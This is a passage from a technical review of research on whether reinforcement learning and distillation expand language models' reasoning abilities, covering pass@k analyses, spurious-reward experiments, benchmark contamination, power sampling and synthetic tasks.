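The ideal result of RL is thus the starting distribution, reweighted by reward. When the reward is 1 or 0, the reweighting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). Suppose that factor is 49. Problem A, with starting odds of 3 to 7, goes to 21 to 1, or about 95%. Problem B, with starting odds of 1 to 49, goes to even odds, or 50%. If the starting model has no chance of solving a problem, the odds stay at zero.

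Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) show in *The Invisible Leash?* that this ideal reweighting can never lower pass@k. In the earlier example, the success rate on problem B fell from 2% to zero, but ideal RL would have raised it to 50%. The formula therefore explains why RL might fail to add new solutions, but not why real training loses old ones. Many real runs also leave out the drift penalty. When Yue and colleagues added a small one, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 fell substantially, which the formula would not predict.

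The limit is also less strict than it looks, because a language model gives every token some positive probability. No text of finite length has a probability of exactly zero, so in principle reweighting could make any solution common. (Evaluation is a partial exception. Both groups sampled only from the likeliest tokens, those that together held 95% of the probability, which makes some texts impossible in a test.)

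In practice, a very small probability of solving a problem can still have the same effect as zero, because RL reinforces only what the model writes during training. If the model's success rate on a problem is one in a million and it makes 16 attempts on each of 100 passes through the training set, the chance of even one success is 0.16%.

But a model can also get better at a problem by training on other problems. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the solution about 60% of the time, even if it was never rewarded on that problem. Wu and colleagues suggest that something like this happened on the tasks where they saw real gains.

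### Problems gained and lost

An average can hide a good deal of turnover, so Wu and colleagues went through the results problem by problem. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual questions, with as many as 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem. The table gives the number of questions in each group:

| Model after RL | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
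|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 8,000 attempts on average will miss it completely in more than a third of tests of that size. Chance should produce gains and losses equally often, so it could explain 23 losses against 16 gains, but not 175 against 48.

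The starting models had also solved far more of these questions than they had failed, so there were more solutions to lose than to gain. ProRL-1.5B-v2, which Nvidia trained with an unusually long RL run, started from a model that had solved 2,563 of the questions and failed 841. It lost 7% of the first group and gained 6% of the second. For Skywork-OR1-7B, the share gained was slightly larger than the share lost. The first four models in the table had been distilled from R1 before this RL training, so the comparison shows what RL adds after distillation, which may be less than it adds to a base model.

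The largest effect by far was on reliability. On one set of puzzles about colouring the points of a graph, an earlier version of ProRL raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but both it and its starting model solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL raised single-attempt success from 4% to 28%, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model had solved 40% of the questions and ProRL 30%. On BoxNet, a planning task, ProRL still led its starting model by 49% to 35% after 16,384 attempts.

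The losses probably occur because training makes the model's answers less varied. ProRL's average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, while the entropy of its final answers, a measure of how widely they vary, fell by half. Its choice of individual tokens became slightly more varied over the same training, so the model reached fewer different answers even though its wording varied more. This helps when the most common answer is right, but when it is wrong, further attempts mostly repeat it.

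### Why training favours the easier problems

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, looked for the cause of these losses in the training algorithm. They distinguish a model's accuracy, its average success rate, from its capability, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. They say a model can solve a problem if its success rate on that problem is above a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. If 256 attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1.2%.

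In their experiments, RL raised the accuracy of a 1.5B Qwen model on MATH-500 from 60.6% to 74.2%, while pass@256 went from 97.2% to 97.0%. Most of the improvement came from moderately difficult problems. Of the problems that the base model had solved in 65 to 128 of its 256 attempts, 83% were solved more than 128 times after RL. Problems that the base model had never solved hardly improved.

Their explanation relies on the fact that GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that are all wrong. With groups of eight, 85% contain no correct rollout at a success rate of 2%, compared with 6% at a success rate of 30%. Problem B would therefore contribute nothing to most updates, while problem A would contribute to nearly all of them. The same parameters produce the answers to both, so an update that makes A's method more likely can make the method that solves B less likely. After enough such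 updates, the model may stop producing B's solution altogether.

The group's evidence that RL sacrifices hard problems is weaker than this argument. Of the 18 MATH-500 problems that the base model had solved between one and four times, three went unsolved after RL. But an unchanged model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts will fail every attempt in a second set of 256 more than a third of the time, so three out of 18 is close to what chance would produce. The steady fall in Yue and colleagues' test of 821 problems is better evidence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also fits the explanation, since pass@256 improved more consistently than under ordinary RL when a teacher gave the model a little help on problems it always failed.

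Another experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that RL does more than make a model repeat its base model's good answers more often. They fine-tuned the 1.5B base model on its own correct answers, and its test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they fine-tuned it on the RL model's correct answers instead, accuracy rose to 74.2%, nearly the RL model's own 74.8%. They infer that RL produced better answers that were absent from the base model's output. But the base model may have written such answers too rarely for many to appear among the eight or fewer of its answers used for each training question.

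### When distillation extends a model's reach

R1's students beat their base models at every k, but R1 could have passed on new mathematical knowledge as well as a way of reasoning. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two. They had the reasoning model QwQ-32B answer only training questions that the 1.5B base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. They expected a student trained on these answers to learn the teacher's way of reasoning without gaining much new knowledge.

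This student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its pass@k lead over the base model disappeared as k grew, and in places reversed, just as after RL. R1's 1.5B student, however, solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7% and didn't improve with 512. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends capability only when it brings new knowledge.

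The experiment shows that imitating long reasoning isn't enough to let a model solve problems its base model could not, but it doesn't establish that missing knowledge was the reason. The two students also differed in their teacher, the difficulty of their questions and, above all, the amount of data. R1's student had 800,000 examples and the other had at most 30,000. On AIME 2025, the gap between R1's student and the base model is four problems.

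Wu and colleagues compared SFT and RL more closely, using the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. SFT maintained or raised pass@256 on all six tests, while RL with DAPO lowered it on four and raised it on AIME 2024 and 2025. On Minerva, the RL model scored 40.8% with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for the SFT model, but with 256 attempts it scored 55.1%, compared with 66.9% for SFT. So a model can learn from worked solutions without losing coverage, though RL matched or beat SFT with a single attempt on all five tests for which they give the full curves.

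### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All of these counts include any trace that ends in the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that base models often reach the right answer by luck, and that this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts.

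Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same estimator but counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. The number of correct attempts c is replaced by a smaller number d:

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}$$

They also prove that RL should favour sound reasoning even though the reward checks only the answer. The proof assumes that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's traces are sound. If sound traces reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%, the average reward is 0.42. In a large group of rollouts, sound traces have an average advantage of +0.97 and unsound ones −0.24, so training makes sound traces more common. The model must already produce some sound traces for this to work, so the theorem doesn't show that RL can create a kind of reasoning the model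 never produces.

Wen and colleagues compared DAPO-32B with its base model on five tests. The base model caught up when they measured ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. When they measured CoT-Pass@K, the RL model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, whose problems came out too late to be in the base model's training data. The effect was slight on MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics questions.

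People can't read hundreds of thousands of traces, so the group had an 8B model distilled from a later version of R1 judge the reasoning. The model judged each trace several times, and the group reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable for a trace to pass. The group also checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

Random mistakes by the judge probably don't explain the result. Given many attempts, a judge that occasionally passes a bad trace will eventually pass one for almost every problem. That would help whichever model makes more lucky guesses, which Wen and colleagues believe is the base model. A consistent bias would be more damaging. The judge learned from R1's long, careful traces and may reject a base model's short solution as incomplete when the solution only skips steps. Running the same judge several times wouldn't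 correct this bias.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that the base model's correct answers were lucky, and read some traces themselves. On the hardest AIME problems that their 7B base model had solved, they found at least one valid solution for five out of six, leaving aside one doubtful case. For the RL model, they found valid solutions to four out of six. These samples are tiny, but they don't suggest that the base model relied more on luck than the RL model did.

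Programming is a better check, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident. Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross there too. Wen and colleagues point out that the AceReason-Nemotron team found a lasting lead for RL on LiveCodeBench v6. But when Wu and colleagues tested that team's 7B model on the same version with up to 2,048 attempts per problem, it solved 63.4% of the problems after RL and 64.1% before. Lucky guesses probably exaggerate the base models' results on AIME, but they can't explain the whole pattern.

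### Gains early, losses later

Work from 2026 suggests that RL can temporarily expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks the problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RL, but as training went on, the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems. A few of the newly solved problems will be due to chance, because zero successes in 256 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.2%. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained R1's 1.5B student with DAPO. The number of AIME 2025 problems it could solve rose from 21 to 22 partway through training and ended at 20.

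Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, report the same order of events in a trillion-parameter model, far larger than any in the earlier studies. They describe a discovery phase, in which RL widens the range of problems the model can solve, followed by a long phase in which the model becomes more reliable within that range. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints could miss the discovery phase.

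The kind of task may also matter. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tests models that use tools to look up information over several steps. The RL model's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts, while SFT on the same training data narrowed the range of tasks the model could do. Yet RL seemed to work by reweighting the base model's existing strategies towards those that made better use of the information found. This would make sense if long tasks depend on many steps going right in a row, because making each step more reliable can bring a whole task within reach.

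### Does one success in a thousand attempts count as an ability?

Yue and colleagues use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can do, and don't claim that it measures practical usefulness. They acknowledge that even random tokens would solve every problem given an astronomical number of attempts, but argue that a few hundred attempts are feasible.

For some tasks, it is fair to count a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds. A programmer with a good set of tests can run 256 attempts and keep one that passes, so the base model's wider coverage is useful. Coverage also matters for further training, since RL can only reinforce successes that occur. But if a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, at 10,000 tokens each, a solution takes ten million tokens on average.

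A model's rare correct answers are of little use without a way to tell them from its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues' 1.5B base model solved 97.2% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), but its most common answer across those attempts was right for only 72.0% of the problems. After RL, the most common answer was right for 80.8%, although pass@256 was no higher.

Any line between rare success and inability is also arbitrary. On a harder, 20-point version of the graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 88% of the puzzles in one attempt and its starting model solved almost none. With 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 41%, so a researcher who stopped there would conclude that RL had taught the model to solve most of these puzzles. With 4,096 attempts the starting model solved 90%, which would lead the researcher to conclude that it could already solve nearly all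 of them before RL.

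## How much of the reasoning was already in the base model?

Researchers can look for a reasoning model's habits in its base model, or try to bring them out without RL. Neither approach requires deciding how many attempts to allow. The results hardest to reconcile with claims about RL come from experiments in which scores rose even though the reward was replaced with noise.

### Two models and one game

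Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues at Stanford gave two 3B base models the same RL training on the number game Countdown (*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, 2025). Both started with low scores. Qwen2.5-3B's answers became much longer and more accurate around step 30, and after 250 steps the model solved about 60% of the puzzles, while Llama-3.2-3B reached only 30%.

The group suspected that Qwen had better reasoning habits to begin with. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to count four behaviors: checking results, abandoning an approach that fails (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any RL, Qwen did all four more often than Llama. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked.

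Llama and Qwen differ in many ways, so the group trained Llama to show the habits and repeated the RL. For this training, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions that displayed chosen habits for 1,000 puzzles. After RL, Llama matched or beat Qwen. Solutions that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked just as well. Training on empty traces, or on traces of the same length filled with placeholder tokens, left Llama at 30% to 35%, so extra length did not explain the improvement.

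A further test drew its examples of the habits from web pages about mathematics instead of from puzzles. A 32B Qwen model picked out pages that showed the habits and rewrote them as questions, thoughts and answers, 8.3 million tokens in all. After more pre-training on this text, Llama again reached Qwen's level when trained with RL. A control version, trained on the same amount of text in the same format but with few of the habits, improved little.

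In both tests a stronger model wrote the text that gave Llama its habits, so this is also evidence for distillation. Training on a thousand traces, even wrong ones, gave Llama habits that 250 steps of RL had not. A longer run might have produced them, since this one used only four rollouts per puzzle and limited them to 1,024 tokens. Countdown also consists largely of trying combinations, which makes backtracking unusually useful.

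### Saying "wait" before any RL

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's habit of stopping to reconsider is the best-known example of a behaviour that seemed to come from RL alone. To check whether its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already did this, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, sampled eight answers to each of 500 competition problems. They counted self-reflection only where a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini both found it. V3-Base reflected fairly often. In one answer about Pascal's triangle it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested also reflected.

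R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its answers with reflection weren't reliably more accurate than those without. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question on which it sometimes reflected. On nearly half of these questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than the others. Reflection could still be useful, because a model may reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly.

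Liu and colleagues also question what it means that traces grow longer under RL. The original GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If two wrong rollouts have an advantage of −0.58, each token of a 500-token rollout gets ten times the penalty of each token of a 5,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When they removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy didn't fall. Longer traces are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reason better.

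### Better sampling instead of training

If RL mainly makes a model's best answers more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by drawing answers from the "power distribution".

$$p_\alpha(y) \propto p(y)^{\alpha}$$

where p(y) is the probability that the base model gives to a whole answer y. With α = 4, the value they used, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

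This differs from lowering the temperature, the usual way of making a model less random. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of each next token to a power without considering what follows. Suppose a model starts a solution by factoring 40% of the time and then always continues the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts by expanding and then takes one of three routes, each with an overall probability of 20%.

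| Sampling method | Factoring | Expanding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 60% |
| Low temperature (α = 4) | 16% | 84% |
| Power distribution (α = 4) | 84% | 16% |

Low temperature favours expanding because it is the likelier opening. The power distribution favours factoring because it leads to the likeliest complete solution.

Sampling from the power distribution exactly would require the probability of every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to replace the old version y with the new version y′. The probability of replacing it is

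$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y')^{\alpha}\,q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^{\alpha}\,q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

where q(y′|y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current text is y. After ten such proposals the model goes on to the next block. The method uses no training, no reference answers and no reward.

The table compares it with RL on a set of mathematics problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming tasks.

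| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

On MATH-500, power sampling closes about 87% of the gap between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its RL version. Lowering the temperature alone closes 67%, so much of the apparent benefit of RL here comes from making the model less random. Power sampling does better than RL on HumanEval, but the RL model had trained only on mathematics. Power sampling also beats RL with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, but this means little because RL had barely improved that model.

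Power sampling generates about 8.8 times as many tokens per answer, and this extra computation is needed for every question, whereas RL training is done once. It also relies on the model's most likely answers being right, so it can't correct a model that is confidently wrong, as RL can with a reward. The solutions from Karan and Du's RL models were short, averaging 671 tokens, so the result applies to modest RL runs and may not extend to runs like R1-Zero's.

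### Knowing how and knowing when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, intervened inside the base model. They hypothesized that a base model can already check a result or change its approach, and that training mostly teaches it when to do so.

They first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into types, based on the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it writes. To do this they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each set of activations with a few recurring features. This gave between 5 and 15 types per model. They then trained a vector for each type. Adding that vector to the base model's activations made the base model's next token more like the reasoning model's.

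They then built a hybrid of the two models. The base model writes the text, and nothing changes as long as both models would choose the same next token. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which type of step is due, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model. The question is how much of the gap between the two models the hybrid closes. These are some of the results on MATH-500 (the ORZ models had RL alone):

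| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1's 1.5B student | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% |
| R1's 32B student | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for the four RL models. The reported average for distilled models is 11%, but it includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. For the four models distilled only from R1, the average is about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation also teaches new kinds of steps.

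The hybrids for RL models needed a vector at only 5% to 12% of tokens, too few to determine the answers. In the two models checked, the hybrids closed about 77% of the gap, but only 20% to 28% when the type of step was chosen at random. Random vectors made the base model worse.

However, the hybrid still depends on the trained model, which runs beside the base model and intervenes wherever their outputs differ. The vectors also come from training on the trained model's tokens. Choosing when to doubt a step may be the hardest part of reasoning, in which case learning "when" is a large gain. For the 7B and 32B RL models, the hybrid closed only 49% to 60% of the gap on the two harder tests, so much of what RL did remains unexplained. Venhoff and colleagues accept that the figures for distillation may be low because their vectors are bad at capturing what distillation changes.

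### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on deliberately flawed rewards. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, rewards for matching a wrong answer by 24.1, and rewards for merely putting the answer in the required format by 13.8. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1, according to the paper's conference version.

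A random reward should push each token's probability down as often as up, so the pushes should cancel out. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping, GRPO's limit on large updates, upsets this balance. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 50% can move between 40% and 60% before clipping takes effect. Beyond either limit, clipping blocks pushes that would move the token further away but allows those that bring it back. For a token that starts at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore stop that token from falling but never from rising, so on average it becomes more likely.

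Random rewards thus strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, as sampling at low temperature does. For Qwen, this includes reasoning in Python code, a habit that Javaheri and colleagues also saw RL reinforce. Other model families have different habits and don't gain in the same way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and eventually harmed it.

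### A low starting point

Part of Qwen's gain under any reward comes from a poor starting score. Researchers usually wrap each question in a template, a standard text that tells the model how to respond. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does far better without one. The model scored 0% on MATH-500 with the template DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. They suspect that its pre-training included questions joined directly to their answers.

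Several changes to the same model bring it to about the same score on MATH-500:

| Change to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out Qwen's template (Liu and colleagues) | 50.6 | 69.0 |
| Lower temperature (Karan and Du) | 49.6 | 69.0 |
| RL with random rewards (Shao and colleagues) | 49.4 | 70.8 |
| RL with correct rewards (Shao and colleagues) | 49.4 | 78.5 |

The test settings differ somewhat, but the first two changes need no training and give about two-thirds of the gain from RL with correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the *Spurious Rewards* group, reports a similar improvement of 19.4% from an odd prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat showing the base model a few worked examples, which needs no training, before anyone claims it improves reasoning. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on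 a new base model, finds that longer worked examples generally raise MATH-500 scores.

RL with correct rewards still scores eight to ten points higher, and the gap is larger on harder problems. The 7B model that Liu and colleagues trained solved 43.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 16.7% for its base model with the template. Leaving out the template did not raise the base model's score nearly that much.

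### Test problems in the pre-training data

MATH-500 has another weakness as a test of Qwen models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues showed several base models only the first 60% of each problem's text and asked them to continue. The table gives the share of problems whose missing text each model reproduced word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
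| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems without seeing the end of the question. It could not do this with problems published after its release. Its pre-training data almost certainly contained the older problems, often with solutions.

Researchers generated new arithmetic problems of 5 and 10 steps to test whether memorization explains the gains from random rewards. The exact answers have many decimals, so the reward gave partial credit for coming close. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed its best result from 16 attempts before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

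Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that random rewards had only helped Qwen recall solutions. Memory is probably part of the explanation, but long sums also offer less choice between code and prose or between methods, so there may have been fewer useful habits to strengthen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) links the effect of random rewards under clipping mainly to changes in entropy, using training problems that it describes as new to Qwen2.5-Math. The model could still have seen the test problems before, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

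These findings weaken claims that RL works with almost no data or without correct rewards when the evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500. They also make the size of many reported gains doubtful. But they weaken some of the evidence against RL too. Qwen2.5-7B may have memorised some of the AIME 2024 solutions that Yue and colleagues got from it after many attempts. Power sampling favours text to which the model assigns high probability, which would include memorised solutions.

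Results on AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025 are less likely to be inflated by memorization, and so are results from other model families, such as the large gain from RL that Javaheri and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B. Memorization also affects comparisons of RL and distillation less when both start from the same base model, since that model had memorized the same data in both cases.

### What changes inside the network

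RL can usually change every parameter of a model, but *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in practice it changes only a small share. This fits the idea that RL adjusts abilities the model already has. Venhoff and colleagues also cite work by Ward and colleagues, who recovered 73% to 90% of a reasoning model's performance with a very restricted kind of weight change.

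*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares how the two training methods affect attention heads, the components through which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. During distillation and other SFT, heads specialised for reasoning accumulate and stay in use. Under GRPO, relatively few heads become active, and many of those later become inactive, depending on how the reward changes. This is consistent with the results from the hybrids, in which distillation adds more that is new than reinforcement learning does.

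Neither finding shows whether a model has gained an ability. Changing one number in a chess program, for example, can let it search several moves deeper and win games it always lost before. The share of changed parameters also depends on how precisely a researcher stores and compares them, because rounding removes very small changes. A new attention head, meanwhile, may only do more reliably what several others did before.

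Studies of this kind are better suited to explaining a gain that other tests have already established. For example, if RL had improved a model by strengthening recall, the change should be visible in the parts of the network that retrieve memorised text. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to have located such layers in models trained on spurious rewards. To establish that an ability is new, researchers also have to know what the model was trained on before RL, which requires controlling the pre-training data.

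## When does reinforcement learning teach a new skill?

The best evidence that RL can add abilities comes from tasks that pre-training hardly covered. Nvidia made this case in May 2025 with ProRL, a long RL run on more varied tasks than usual. The trained model improved on some tasks where the starting model had failed even with the most attempts tested. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL's gains on two-dimensional letter puzzles as the main example.

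However, ProRL's starting model had already been trained on R1's reasoning traces, so it may have learned the methods from R1 but used them very rarely. The graph-colouring puzzles also showed that some of the starting model's failures disappear with more attempts. To avoid such doubts, several groups invented their own tasks, so that they knew much better what a model had learned before RL.

### Two functions in a row

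*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that knows two functions can learn through RL to apply one after the other. The researchers wrote 25 string functions and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another appends the string's mirror image. Applying them in that order turns "tihess" into "tihes" and then "tihessehit", while the opposite order gives "tihesehit". A problem's level is the number of functions it nests.

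In the first stage of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given the definition of a single function and worked out its output. The group kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts so that the model would have to recall each function from its name, and fine-tuned it on about 116,000 of these examples.

In the second stage, the model practised without definitions, either by RL or by rejection fine-tuning (RFT), in which a model repeatedly trains on its own correct attempts. The group trained on combinations of some functions and tested on combinations of the others. These are the test scores in per cent:

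| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| RFT on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| RL on pairs | 64 | 27 |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to about 15%. On the deeper problems, the starting model didn't catch up when given more attempts. With five functions, a model trained by RL on both single functions and pairs beat the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with roughly 1,000. With one or two functions, the gap shrank with more attempts, as it had in the tests by Yue and colleagues.

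RL also changed the kinds of errors the model made. Before RL, more than half of its answers to three-function problems did not account for the nesting. After RL on two-function problems, none of its answers had this error, and most of the remaining mistakes came from misapplying a single function.

Part of this ability carried over to Countdown, the number game. The group first taught a model the basics of both tasks, then trained it with RL on strings alone. Its accuracy on Countdown puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. RL on single string functions raised accuracy only to about 20%, and a model that had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

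We can infer little about distillation from the comparison with RFT, because the RFT model had no teacher. A model that rarely combines functions correctly produces few good examples to learn from, whereas a teacher could supply as many as needed.

### From no successes to nearly all

The string model could already solve some nested problems before RL. Sun and colleagues started with problems their model never solved before RL. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes tasks based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for these tasks, in which a program can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and choose the robot's next destination based on the colour it finds. In the HAS family of problems, the program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such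 as green, green, red, blue, blue.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test case, therefore made no progress. Rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed gave GRPO differences to learn from, because two failing programs could now earn different rewards. But this partial credit stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 was fully correct.

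After Sun and colleagues switched back to the strict reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose steeply. By the end, the model could solve the whole family. They call the jump "grokking", a term for sudden generalisation after a long period without visible progress.

The sudden rise on the chart may come from gradual growth in the success rate. Each success makes further successes more likely, so a very low success rate can grow roughly exponentially. If the rate starts at 0.001% and doubles every 45 steps, it takes about 450 steps to reach 1% and only about 300 more to approach 100%. The model may also have been able to solve these problems occasionally from the start, since zero successes in 12,800 attempts is compatible with an average success rate of about 0.02%. Even so, the experiment shows that RL can make a model reliably find solutions that were previously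 out of practical reach.

Partial credit was not enough for the model to learn every family. On a harder one called PREPEND, the share of test cases passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Practice on easier families could replace partial credit, but only if they were closely related to the target. Training on another pattern-matching family prepared the model for HAS, but training on an equally difficult family, in which the program reads colours as binary digits and compares numbers, did not.

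### The edge of competence

Both studies used models that had been through ordinary pre-training on text the researchers couldn't inspect. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled that stage too. They trained models of only 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems, each needing between 2 and 10 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

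They then ran RL on problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. No version improved pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations, although pass@1 rose. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pre-training range, raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too familiar or too hard.

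To see why difficulty matters so much, suppose a model gets each operation right 70% of the time and makes six attempts per problem during training.

| Operations | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 128 attempts | Groups of six with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 97% | 16% |
| 14 | 0.7% | 58% | 4% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.5% |

Pass@128 has almost no room to rise on problems with 10 operations, and on those with 20, nearly every group fails completely, so GRPO learns nothing. Problems with 14 operations leave room for improvement and still produce some successes. If practice on them raises the success rate per operation to 90%, the model will solve a 20-operation problem in 12% of single attempts. Practice on 10-operation problems helped less in the experiment, even though by this calculation it should help just as much. The reason is presumably that longer problems also require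 other things, such as keeping track of more intermediate results.

Zhang and colleagues call this region the edge of competence, and recommend training on problems that a model fails in one attempt but solves when given many. The edge moves as the model improves, so the problems need to be selected again. Mistral did something similar when it regraded its problems with a stronger model.

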